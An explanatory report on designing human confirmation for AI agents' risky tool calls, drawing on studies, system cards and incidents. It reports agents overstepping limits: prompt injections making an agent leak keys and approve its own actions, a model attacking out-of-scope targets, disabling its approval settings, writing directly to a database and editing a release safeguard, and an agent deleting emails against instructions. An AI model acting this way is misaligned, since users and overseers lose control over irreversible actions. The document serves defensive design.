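Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 adversarial scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with prompt injections. None of the attacks succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, prompt injections got the agent to leak private keys and, in one case, to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. The protections clearly matter as a group, but the test didn't measure how much the guard contributed. In one scenario, the researchers directly told the agent to print the system's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The agent did so, and leaked nothing only because the sandbox contained no sensitive keys.

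### How accurately a model sorts tools

Yan tested a narrower kind of judgement, whether a model can sort tools by their consequences. Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's name, description and expected arguments, then labelled the tool by what it can do (read, create, delete, send, spend and so on), the sensitivity of the data and externality. A tool could have several action labels.

For comparison, Yan picked 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and three people labelled them independently. Their labels agreed closely. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then tested the model on the other 100 without changing the instructions further.

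On those 100 unseen tools, the model's full set of action labels matched the human set 69.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 90.0% when only the main action had to match. For example, if a tool mainly spends money but also emails a receipt, labelling it only "spend" would pass the looser test and fail the strict one. That mistake wouldn't affect a user who only wants to confirm spending, but a user who wants to confirm every outgoing message would get no prompt before the email was sent. Agreement with the human labels was 77.8% for data sensitivity and 86.9% for externality.

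Simpler methods did worse than the model, although one came fairly close on the main action. Searching each tool's name and description for words such as "delete" identified the main action correctly for 78.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 90.0% for the model. The gap was much wider for complete sets of labels, where the word search got 43.3% right and the model 72.5%. The model's figures include the 20 tools used to refine its instructions, which probably raises them slightly. A word list is quick and gives the same answer every time, so it could serve as a second check.

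Yan then simulated how these errors would affect a user's rules by testing a ban on each type of action. The model missed 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of those it should have let through. The same kind of miss would undermine a rule to ask for confirmation, because a spending tool without a "spend" label would run without a question. A miss is worse than an unnecessary stop because it removes the protection without anyone noticing, while an unnecessary stop wastes some of the user's time.

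Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence in a label reduced the misses from 14% to 11% but raised the unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Repeating the classification exposed more of the uncertainty. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. A harness could label each new tool several times and have a person settle any disagreements.

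The test set was deliberately hard, so the error rates for ordinary tools are probably lower. But the descriptions all came from real tools and were written without intent to deceive, and Yan did not test misleading ones. The human annotators also worked from the descriptions without running the tools, so a perfect score would only show that the model's labels match the ones people give after reading the same descriptions. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own, and used hand-checked labels in a separate experiment with users. An organisation with a few dozen tools could check its labels by hand in an afternoon.

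Even perfect labels would only describe the tool, because Yan's classifier never sees the arguments of a particular call.

### When asking is worth its cost

Criteria and labels help to identify risky calls, but they leave open how risky a call has to be before the harness should interrupt someone. One way to answer this is to compare the expected cost of asking with that of running the call. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, credit the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with earlier models of this type, which used expected utility to decide whether software should act on a single occasion. A simple version needs six quantities:

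- *p* is the chance that the call is unwanted.
- *d* is the chance that the person catches an unwanted call when asked.
- *L* is the loss if an unwanted call runs.
- *c* is the cost of asking, mostly the person's time.
- *f* is the chance that the person wrongly refuses a good call.
- *B* is the cost of that refusal.

If the harness runs the call without asking, the expected cost is p × L. If it asks, it always pays c. It still suffers the loss when the call is unwanted and the person misses it, which adds p × (1 − d) × L. And it sometimes loses a good call, which adds (1 − p) × f × B. Asking is cheaper when the sum of those three terms is less than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves the rule:

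> Ask when p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the expected loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the loss that asking causes through time spent and mistaken refusals.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose 2% of payments to a supplier's new account are fraudulent or mistaken, and a person shown the details catches half of those. A minute of the user's time costs €0.50. The user wrongly refuses 5% of good payments, and each wrong refusal costs €20 in late fees and extra work. For the invoice, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × €4,870 = €48.70, and the right side is €0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 × €20 = €1.48. Asking is worthwhile, and would be even if some of the guesses were off by a factor of ten.

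Now suppose the agent is about to move a private reminder in the user's calendar. It gets the time wrong in 5% of cases, and a wrong time costs €2 to fix. A wrong refusal costs €1, and the other numbers stay the same. The left side is €0.05 and the right side is about €0.55, so the harness shouldn't ask. Asking would be worth the cost only if the agent were wrong more than half the time.

The rule can also give different decisions for the same tool and amount. For a payment to Northfield's old account, p might be 0.0002 instead of 0.02. The expected benefit of asking then falls to €0.49, less than the €1.50 cost, so the agent shouldn't ask. The agent can tell the two cases apart with one lookup in the payment history.

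#### What happens when people miss more

The value of asking depends heavily on d, which falls if people stop reading the prompts or if a prompt leaves out information they need. In the table, everything else about the invoice stays the same.

| Chance of catching a bad payment (d) | Loss prevented by asking | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €48.70 | €1.48 | €47.22 |
| 10% | €9.74 | €1.48 | €8.26 |
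| 2% | €1.95 | €1.48 | €0.47 |
| 1% | €0.97 | €1.48 | −€0.51 |

At 1%, the rule is not to ask, and a prompt like "Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?" might well perform that badly. But it would be strange to run the payment without asking just because the prompt isn't useful, since the expected loss is still about €97.

The rule leaves out a third option, which is to refuse the call and let the user make the payment themselves. With the same numbers, refusing every such payment costs 0.98 × €20, or €19.60. Asking costs €50.18 when d is 50%, because half of the bad payments still go through. Refusing is therefore the cheapest of the three options, and asking becomes cheaper only if people catch more than about 81% of bad payments. Different guesses would change that figure, but if people are unlikely to spot the problem with a dangerous call, blocking it may be better than asking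 for confirmation.

The rule also treats each call in isolation. If fatigue is real, every request makes the next one slightly less effective. For example, if a run of trivial prompts lowered d for the Northfield payment from 50% to 10%, the expected loss on that payment would rise by about €39, which no calculation for the trivial calls would have included. There is too little evidence on how quickly d falls to estimate this effect reliably, but it is a reason to set the threshold for asking somewhat above the break-even point.

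Using expected cost also means treating a 2% chance of losing €4,870 the same as a certain loss of €97.40, though a small business with little cash might reasonably consider the first worse. The value of p is hard to estimate when an attacker chooses the moment to act. The rule is most useful when the expected cost is clearly high or clearly low, because rough guesses are good enough in those cases.

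#### Mistaken refusals and repeated questions

Mistaken refusals limit the value of asking for confirmation, even though they seem harmless next to a lost payment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows how in a theoretical model of a machine whose objective is to preserve people's ability to achieve their goals. The machine has two reasons to ask before an irreversible action: the command might be a mistake, and carrying it out would take away the person's chance to reverse the decision.

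In one example, a person orders one of two actions and must confirm the order a set number of times before the machine acts. The person picks the wrong action at each step with a fixed probability, and the process restarts if the choices disagree. With a mistake rate of 10% and a small penalty for delay, the best number of confirmations is one. Putting other mistake rates into the same formula gives none at 1%, two at 30% and none again at 49%. A higher mistake rate at first makes checking the order more important, but eventually the confirmations become so unreliable that they mostly delay correct orders.

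In the model, each answer is an independent attempt to get it right. Real answers probably aren't independent, since most Firefox users who had clicked twice to get past a security warning clicked the third time too.

### Checkpoints in a multi-step task

The expected-cost rule applies to one call at a time, but agents often work through dozens of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil later ones. If an agent matches an invoice to the wrong supplier early in a long bookkeeping task, all its later work on that invoice may need redoing. Zhou and colleagues ask how often the user should check the work in such cases.

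They began by watching eight people use three existing agents, which mostly let users check the result only at the end. Seven were dissatisfied with this. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning and scanned the steps for the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the remaining steps. Checking late therefore takes longer, because there are more steps to search and more to repeat. Checking after every step avoids this extra work, but the checks themselves take time.

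The model looks for the schedule with the lowest expected time. Each step has a probability of being right, and after the first error everything counts as wrong until the user corrects it. If each step is right 90% of the time, for example, the chance that the first error comes in the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time for the rest of the task is:

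> T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error by j) × T\*(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + T\*(m − 1)]

T\*(k) is the expected time from step k onwards with the best choice of later checks. If there is no error at the check, the task continues from j. If there is an error, the user spends time finding it, correcting it and redoing the work, and checking resumes from the last good step because the repeated steps could fail again. A computer can solve this by starting at the final step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

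Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They did each type of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with only a final check, with an error in the same place both times. In the model's calculations, each step was right between 87.5% and 93% of the time. Because the tasks had 8 to 16 steps, the chance of getting a whole task right was only about a third.

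Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Time fell by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but rose by 4.5% for late errors. People also spent 38% less time on each check, presumably because they had fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check at the end.

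This is good evidence that when an agent makes a mistake, checking along the way works better than checking only at the end. It is weaker evidence for the model's schedule, because participants never tried another one, such as a check after every fourth step. The researchers compared other schedules only in simulations. Each paired comparison also contained an agent error. Without one, the intermediate checks would have taken time and saved none, so their advantage should shrink as agents become more reliable.

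Users may resist a confirmation schedule that matches the agent's actual error rate. Participants expected fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at them. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating each step's estimated success rate as the agent succeeds or fails. The harness could then check often at first and less often once the agent has a good record on that kind of step.

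Zhou and colleagues' model counts only time, and they assume that the agent can redo a bad step. Neither simplification is adequate for a bank transfer. If the agent sends €4,870 to a thief and the next check comes two steps later, the user will find the error too late to correct it. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. For now, a harness can use a schedule like theirs for the reversible parts of a task, such as collecting invoices and matching them to orders, and apply the expected-cost rule to each payment before it runs.

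## Making sure the agent asks

Once developers have decided which calls need confirmation, there are four ways to require it. Developers can train the model to ask, or someone can give it written instructions to ask. The harness can hold the call until a person answers. The service that receives the call, which for the Northfield payment is the bank, can also wait for its own customer to confirm. Training and written instructions work only if the model then asks. The harness and the bank can stop a payment whatever the model does, but they usually have less information about what the user wanted.

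### Training the model to ask

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. Since then, it has published figures on how often its agents ask for confirmation. The harness of an agent like Operator receives calls such as "click", with a position on the screen. These calls don't show whether the button is labeled "Pay" or "Help", which is a good reason to let the model that processes the page decide when to ask.

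OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied Operator's release, describes how the company decided which actions need the user's confirmation. Staff listed tasks that users might request and the actions involved, graded them by possible harm and by how easily someone could undo the result, and wrote a policy based on those grades. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the policy. In one example, a user tells Operator to delete all the emails under a certain label. Operator selects the emails, stops, and asks whether to proceed. The user answers in the chat, and the model continues or changes course. If the model clicks "Delete" without asking, its training provides no further check.

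Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling everyday requests and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then tested the trained model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation on 92% of the actions that needed it (its recall), so about one in twelve went ahead without a question.

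OpenAI credits confirmations with reducing the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which seems optimistic. If the model asks for confirmation 92% of the time and all mistakes count equally, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked to confirm to reach that figure. Research on warnings and permissions gives little reason to expect users to catch that many.

OpenAI published similar scores for three later releases. OpenAI (2025) reran the test in May on a version of Operator built on its o3 model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the product that combined Operator with a research tool, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers a general model that can also operate a computer.

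| Model | Tasks | General score | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 607 | 92% | not given | not given |
| o3 Operator (May 2025) | same test | 94% | 100% | not given |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | not given | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | not given | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The general scores don't form a trend, because the test changed. When OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with the two versions of Operator, the Operator versions scored 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than in their own reports. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT agent's 91.0% was an underestimate, because many apparent failures were grading errors. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on a new version of the test, and it got the same scores as the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking.

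The perfect scores for payments are encouraging, but how much they show depends on the number of tasks, which is missing. If a model asks in all of 50 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. The 99.9% for high-stakes messages probably reflects at least several hundred graded attempts, because one failure in fewer attempts would have produced a lower score, but those attempts could be repeated runs of a few tasks.

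Recall also doesn't penalise unnecessary questions. A model that requested confirmation before every click would score 100%, though its users would soon want to turn it off. OpenAI tracks unnecessary confirmation requests separately, among its checks for deceptive behaviour. None of these scores measure whether the question included the fact that mattered, so a model could pass by asking "Shall I pay Northfield?" without mentioning the new account.

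For some tasks, OpenAI trained its agents to refuse instead of asking. Operator was supposed to refuse all banking transactions, and it refused in 94% of test cases involving these and other high-risk tasks. In similar tests, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. Both agents should therefore have declined the Northfield transfer, but an agent trained to refuse can fail to do so, just as an agent trained to ask can.

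### The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it

A model may not ask even when it can identify the danger. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this on nine models. They began with 934 runs by agents in a simulator, where a language model plays the part of the tools, and reduced these to 328 distinct runs containing a risky action. Each run became three tests:

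- In the knowledge test, the model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they were important, and answered whether this was risky.
- In the identification test, it answered the same question about the full record of the run, with the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies.
- In the execution test, it took over the run just before the risky action and decided what to do next.

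All the models passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests. On average, they passed 78.2% of the identification tests and 13.3% of the execution tests. The best model passed about a quarter of the execution tests. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identifying risks and avoiding them. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, also had this gap.

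The design of the tests probably exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model inclined to answer "yes" would do well on the first two tests without much understanding. The cases also came from runs where agents had already gone wrong, which makes them harder than ordinary tasks. In the execution test, only the highest of four safety grades counted as a pass. But the drop is too large to dismiss. Even if a model sensibly answers that deleting a production database is dangerous, the developer has learned very little about what it will do with a delete tool.

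Two of the remedies that Tang and colleagues tested help show why it matters where the requirement is placed. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test was 14% with no help. Adding safety guidelines to the agent's instructions raised it to 45%. Having the same model check each proposed action in a separate step, using a short summary of the situation, raised it to 69%. (The paper reports a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but that figure matches the rise in the pass rate in percentage points.) A model does better when it checks proposed actions separately than when it acts as the agent, though it still missed nearly a third of these hard cases.

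The models in the study date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave better, but there is some evidence that the problem persists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult security exercises. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always addressed what was in scope for the exercise, yet the model often went on to attack targets outside that scope. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after its reasoning had identified them as automated.

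The institute simulated the whole exercise, so nobody was harmed. Astra often considered that the environment might not be real, and it might be more careful with a real company's systems. But the result shows that an agent can ask for permission and then fail to wait for the answer, two behaviors that the recall scores don't measure separately.

### Putting the requirement in written instructions

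Anyone can write a confirmation rule. A company offering an agent usually puts its rules in a system message, which the model receives before the conversation, while a user can type "ask me before you pay anyone". The harness sends the rule to the model along with the task, the conversation and the results of earlier calls. The model then produces either a tool call or a question. The rule makes a question more likely, but it can't block a tool call if the model produces one anyway.

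GPT-5.4 Thinking combines training and instructions. OpenAI had previously trained one fixed confirmation policy into the model, but it trained this version to follow whatever policy its instructions contain. Those instructions include platform-level rules for high-risk actions and further rules from developers. OpenAI can therefore correct its own rules quickly, without training a new model. Developers using OpenAI's API can set their own policy, so an accounting firm could require the agent to ask before changing a supplier's bank details. As of March 2026, users could not yet customise the policy.

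OpenAI measured how well the written policy works for Astra. The tests used realistic email, messaging, sales and project software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI counted bad outcomes rather than questions. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes for Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
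|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the bad outcomes tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A page of instructions prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. Astra already did much better without the instructions, and they helped it only a little. Without a task count, nobody can tell whether the overall drop from 3.4% to 3.0% was more than chance. The tests were deliberately hard, so ordinary users should see lower rates. But the better model with the default policy still made an unauthorised transaction in about 1 in 23 cases, which is too often to rely on it for a payment like Northfield's.

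The wording of the instructions also matters. In the security exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Similarly, "ask before paying an account that has not been paid before" is a better instruction than "be careful with payments", which leaves the model to interpret "careful".

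#### The deleted inbox

An agent can fail to follow even a clear instruction in the middle of a task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. After she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

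Yue wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that she had told the agent to confirm before acting, and then found herself "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered the agent by instant message to stop. It did not, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure occurred during compaction, when agent software shortens the earlier part of a long session to fit the model's text limit. If the shortened version left out Yue's instruction, the model could no longer follow it. That would also explain why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox, which may have been too small to reach the limit. These reports rely on Yue's own account, so compaction is a likely but unconfirmed cause. Whatever the cause, the requirement and the order to stop were only text given to the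 model, and neither could block the delete tool.

Long sessions can weaken instructions even without compaction. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents powered by Astra that run continuously and take on one task after another. In one test, the limits on what a dot could do changed from task to task, often without the user spelling this out. Dots went moderately beyond their authority in 8.6% of samples when five tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. OpenAI found no severe violations, but a user who relies on an early rule still has some reason to repeat it after several tasks.

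Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI gave dots their own confirmation policy and gave it a higher priority in the harness than its Codex agent's policy had. Early testing had found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. After OpenAI revised the policy, the problems went away in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. Putting the policy above the user's instruction is sensible for dangerous actions, though it may annoy a user who has thought about the risks.

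An attacker who controls something the agent reads can add instructions to it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, estimated that at least one of 15 prompt injection attempts in a given scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra. An injection that can get a model to send money may also be able to get it to treat the payment as already approved, and a forged invoice could easily include a line stating that the user has agreed.

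### Holding the call in the harness

When the model proposes the Northfield transfer, the harness checks it against rules based on criteria like those in the previous section. If a rule requires confirmation, the harness stores the call and shows the request to the user. It runs the call only after the user approves it. If the user refuses, the harness sends the model a message saying so. The transfer does not go out while the user is deciding, whatever text the model produces.

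A harness like this would probably have prevented the loss of Yue's emails. The rule "hold every delete call" would have been in the program's settings, where compaction could not remove it, and the first deletion would have waited for her approval. The harness would also have needed a stop button that blocked further calls, so that she didn't have to reason with the agent by text.

OpenAI used a cruder control of this kind in ChatGPT agent. In "watch mode", which applies on sensitive sites such as email and banking, the software pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or moves to another page. No model has to detect the risky click, but the user has to spot it in time, and may be active without paying attention. The user also loses much of the benefit of having an agent, since they can't do anything else while it works.

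The harness's guarantee covers only calls that pass through it and match a rule. If a developer has labelled the payment tool as harmless, the harness runs it without confirmation. If the rule covers only the payment tool and the agent can also run shell commands, the agent might use a short script to make a payment through the bank's API. The rule would not apply because the script would run as a shell command, not as a call to the payment tool. An agent might do this without malice if the payment tool returned an error and the script looked like a helpful workaround.

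OpenAI found examples of such workarounds when it replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with Astra as the agent and a model simulating the tools. A monitoring system flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, about 6 in 10,000 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Such cases were rare, but this one matters to anyone relying on confirmations because a single change also removed later requests for approval. The harness should treat any change to its approval settings as a high-stakes call, or keep those settings out of the agent's reach.

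An agent can also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested what agents do after Codex's automated reviewer, a second model that checks certain commands, has blocked an action and told them not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. With ordinary obstacles, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and a person might have done the same. But if a user refuses the Northfield transfer, the harness should also recognise the same transfer split into two payments of €2,435 to the same account.

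### Letting the receiving service ask

The bank can require confirmation itself. When the agent requests a transfer, the bank records it as pending and sends the payee, account and amount to its own app on the customer's phone. The bank sends the money only after the customer approves with a fingerprint or passcode that the agent does not have. This works whether the request came from a payment tool, a script or a browser. It also works if the agent's developers never thought about confirmations, or if an attacker has taken over the harness.

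Confirmation works only if the agent can't give the approval itself. If the bank emails a confirmation code and the agent can read the customer's inbox, the agent can enter the code. The same is true if the customer gives the agent their banking password and access to their unlocked phone. Agents are good at finding six-digit codes, so in both cases the agent can pass the check without the customer's approval.

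An agent may also be able to bypass a service's confirmation step. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user wanted fake members added to a test workspace. The normal interface rejected Astra's request, so it used an administrator's connection to write the members directly into the database. A confirmation step on a company's website doesn't protect a database that the same agent can access directly. In a third case, a safeguard allowed software releases only from the main branch, the reviewed version of the code. Astra edited the release script to allow an exception. The safeguard was in a file that the agent could change, although it looked like a control on the receiving side.

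The service also has only part of the context. A bank can tell from the payment history that Northfield's bank details are new to this customer, and can point that out, but it doesn't know that the agent took the account number from an emailed invoice, or that the user asked only for "the outstanding invoice" to be settled. An email provider has even less to go on, because it can see that an agent is sending a message to 40 people but not whether the user wanted them all to read it. Users also have no control over most of the services involved. If a supplier's ordering website accepts orders without confirmation, the harness is the last place to stop one.

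### Combining judgement with a fixed stop

The argument for relying on the model is that only it has the whole context. It has the user's request, the invoice and the earlier steps, and in a browser it may be the only part of the system that can tell what a button does. A fixed rule either misses unusual cases or stops so many ordinary ones that people approve them without reading them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's own alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) as the main safeguard against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional one.

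The case against relying on a habit is that it can still fail, however good it becomes. At 92% recall, the model fails to ask about 8% of risky actions, and these are not spread at random. An attacker will look for the cases where the model fails to ask and use them repeatedly. The same misjudgement can also lead the model both to choose the wrong action and not to ask about it. If Astra takes an invoice as proof of a supplier's account number, it has no reason to ask about the account.

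Both arguments are right, but about different tool calls. Many minor actions depend on context for their meaning, and nobody could write a rule to cover them, so a model that asks 94% of the time is more useful. Software can recognise a few actions, such as payments, deletions and permission changes, by checking their names and arguments. There is little reason to accept 94% for those when the harness can hold every one it recognises for confirmation.

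A combined design can have the harness enforce a fixed minimum set of confirmations and let the model add to it. For example, the harness always holds payments to new accounts. The model can request confirmation for anything else that looks wrong, such as a duplicate invoice, but it cannot cancel a stop that the harness has imposed. A prompt injection can then, at worst, remove the model's extra questions. If the model could also release held calls, an injection might remove the minimum as well.

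Magentic-UI's action guard instead has a model decide whether uncertain actions need approval. This handles browser clicks better, but an error by the model can let a click through without the approval it needed. OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent combined a model trained to ask for confirmation with refusals, watch mode and a monitor for prompt injections. These safeguards partly compensate for one another's failures. For instance, watch mode still applies on an email site if the model fails to ask.

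A second layer could reduce the number of risky actions that go ahead without confirmation. Yan's classifier missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped, and the original Operator failed to ask about 8% of risky actions. If these failures were independent, about 1.1% of risky actions would get past both. This estimate is rough because the figures come from unrelated tests. The failures also probably would not be independent, since a misleading tool description could cause both the classifier and the model to fail.

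### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The nearest requirement covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

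High-risk systems include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be high-risk. Paying a small firm's suppliers would not normally be a listed purpose, so Article 14 would not require anyone to ask about the Northfield payment.

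The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Singapore's guidance addresses agents more directly. In January 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The framework is voluntary, but it would cover the Northfield transfer, which the bank cannot recall.

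## What a confirmation request must say

Once the harness has stopped the Northfield payment, it has to put the decision to the user. A full request could read like this:

> Pay €4,870 to an account you have never paid?
>
> The invoice carries the name Northfield Supplies, but your last six payments to Northfield went to a different account. The bank cannot recall the money after sending it.
>
> Last six payments: account ending 2048
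>
> This payment: account ending 7731 (show full numbers)
>
> The assistant has not checked whether the new account belongs to Northfield. You can check by calling Northfield on a number from an older invoice.
>
> You asked: "Pay the outstanding invoice from Northfield Supplies." The account number comes from a PDF attached to an email you received on 5 October. (open PDF) (open email)
>
> [Don't pay this account] [Don't pay this invoice] [Pay €4,870 to the account ending 7731]
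>
> If you don't answer by 17:00 on Friday, the assistant will not pay. The invoice is due on 16 October.

The request covers eight fields, some of which share a sentence:

1. the action, stated as a consequence
2. the exact target and amount, with names in place of codes
3. what will change, as a preview or a before-and-after comparison
4. whether and how someone can undo it
5. why the agent proposes it, and which message or page prompted it
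6. what departs from the task or from past practice
7. what the harness could not check
8. the choices, and what happens if nobody answers

### Microsoft's guidance for security warnings

Much of this list is older than AI agents. In *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings* (2011), Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack describe how their team at Microsoft advised the company's engineers to make warnings Necessary, Explained, Actionable and Tested. A warning is "Necessary" only when the system cannot safely decide or wait. "Tested" means having many people look at the warning and running formal usability tests.

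"Actionable" is the most demanding of the four. It requires steps the user could realistically take to reach the right decision, whether or not there is an attack. Phoning Northfield would be one such step, but the prompt "Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?" offers none.

For "Explained", the team wrote a second list, SPRUCE:

- *Source*: which application raised the question, and which file, website or other item the user is being asked to trust.
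- *Process*: the steps the user can take to decide well.
- *Risk*: what could happen if the user gets it wrong.
- *Unique knowledge*: what the user knows and the system doesn't.
- *Choices*: the options, what each will do, and a recommendation.
- *Evidence*: the facts the user should take into account, such as who published a program.

The Register's *Microsoft to devs* (2012) reported that Microsoft later released the guidance to outside developers, with mini-posters for their cubicles. The 2011 paper offers little evidence that the guidance worked. It reports that engineers remembered the acronym, "or at least remember that there is an acronym", but includes no test of whether their warnings led to better decisions.

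For agents, SPRUCE also needs a heading for undoing an action and one for comparing the action with what the user asked for. The comparison would have made little sense in a browser warning, since the user had chosen to visit the website. An agent chooses its own steps, so the user needs to know whether a step belongs to the task.

### An experiment with four kinds of request

Few controlled studies compare generic and specific approval prompts for agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each approved or denied 12 actions that an agent proposed. Six of the actions broke a restriction the user had set.

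In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to fill a file called report.csv with raw, unsummarised rows from the invoices. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the auditor would receive the raw rows, which the user ruled out.

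Twenty people used each of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the tool's exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all the agent's actions. The fourth had the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and summarized their combined effect in one statement just above the buttons. For report.csv, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

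| Interface | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the fullest request approved fewer than half as many harmful actions as people who saw the short description, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of each addition to the request is less certain. Adding the arguments lowered harmful approvals by 11.7 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval, treating every decision as independent, runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 24. The real uncertainty is greater because each person made several decisions.

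Hossain and colleagues were most interested in the last step, from the log to the consequence statement, because it changed only how the facts were organised. Their adjusted estimate is a fall of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Organising the facts therefore probably helps, but the result is also consistent with no difference.

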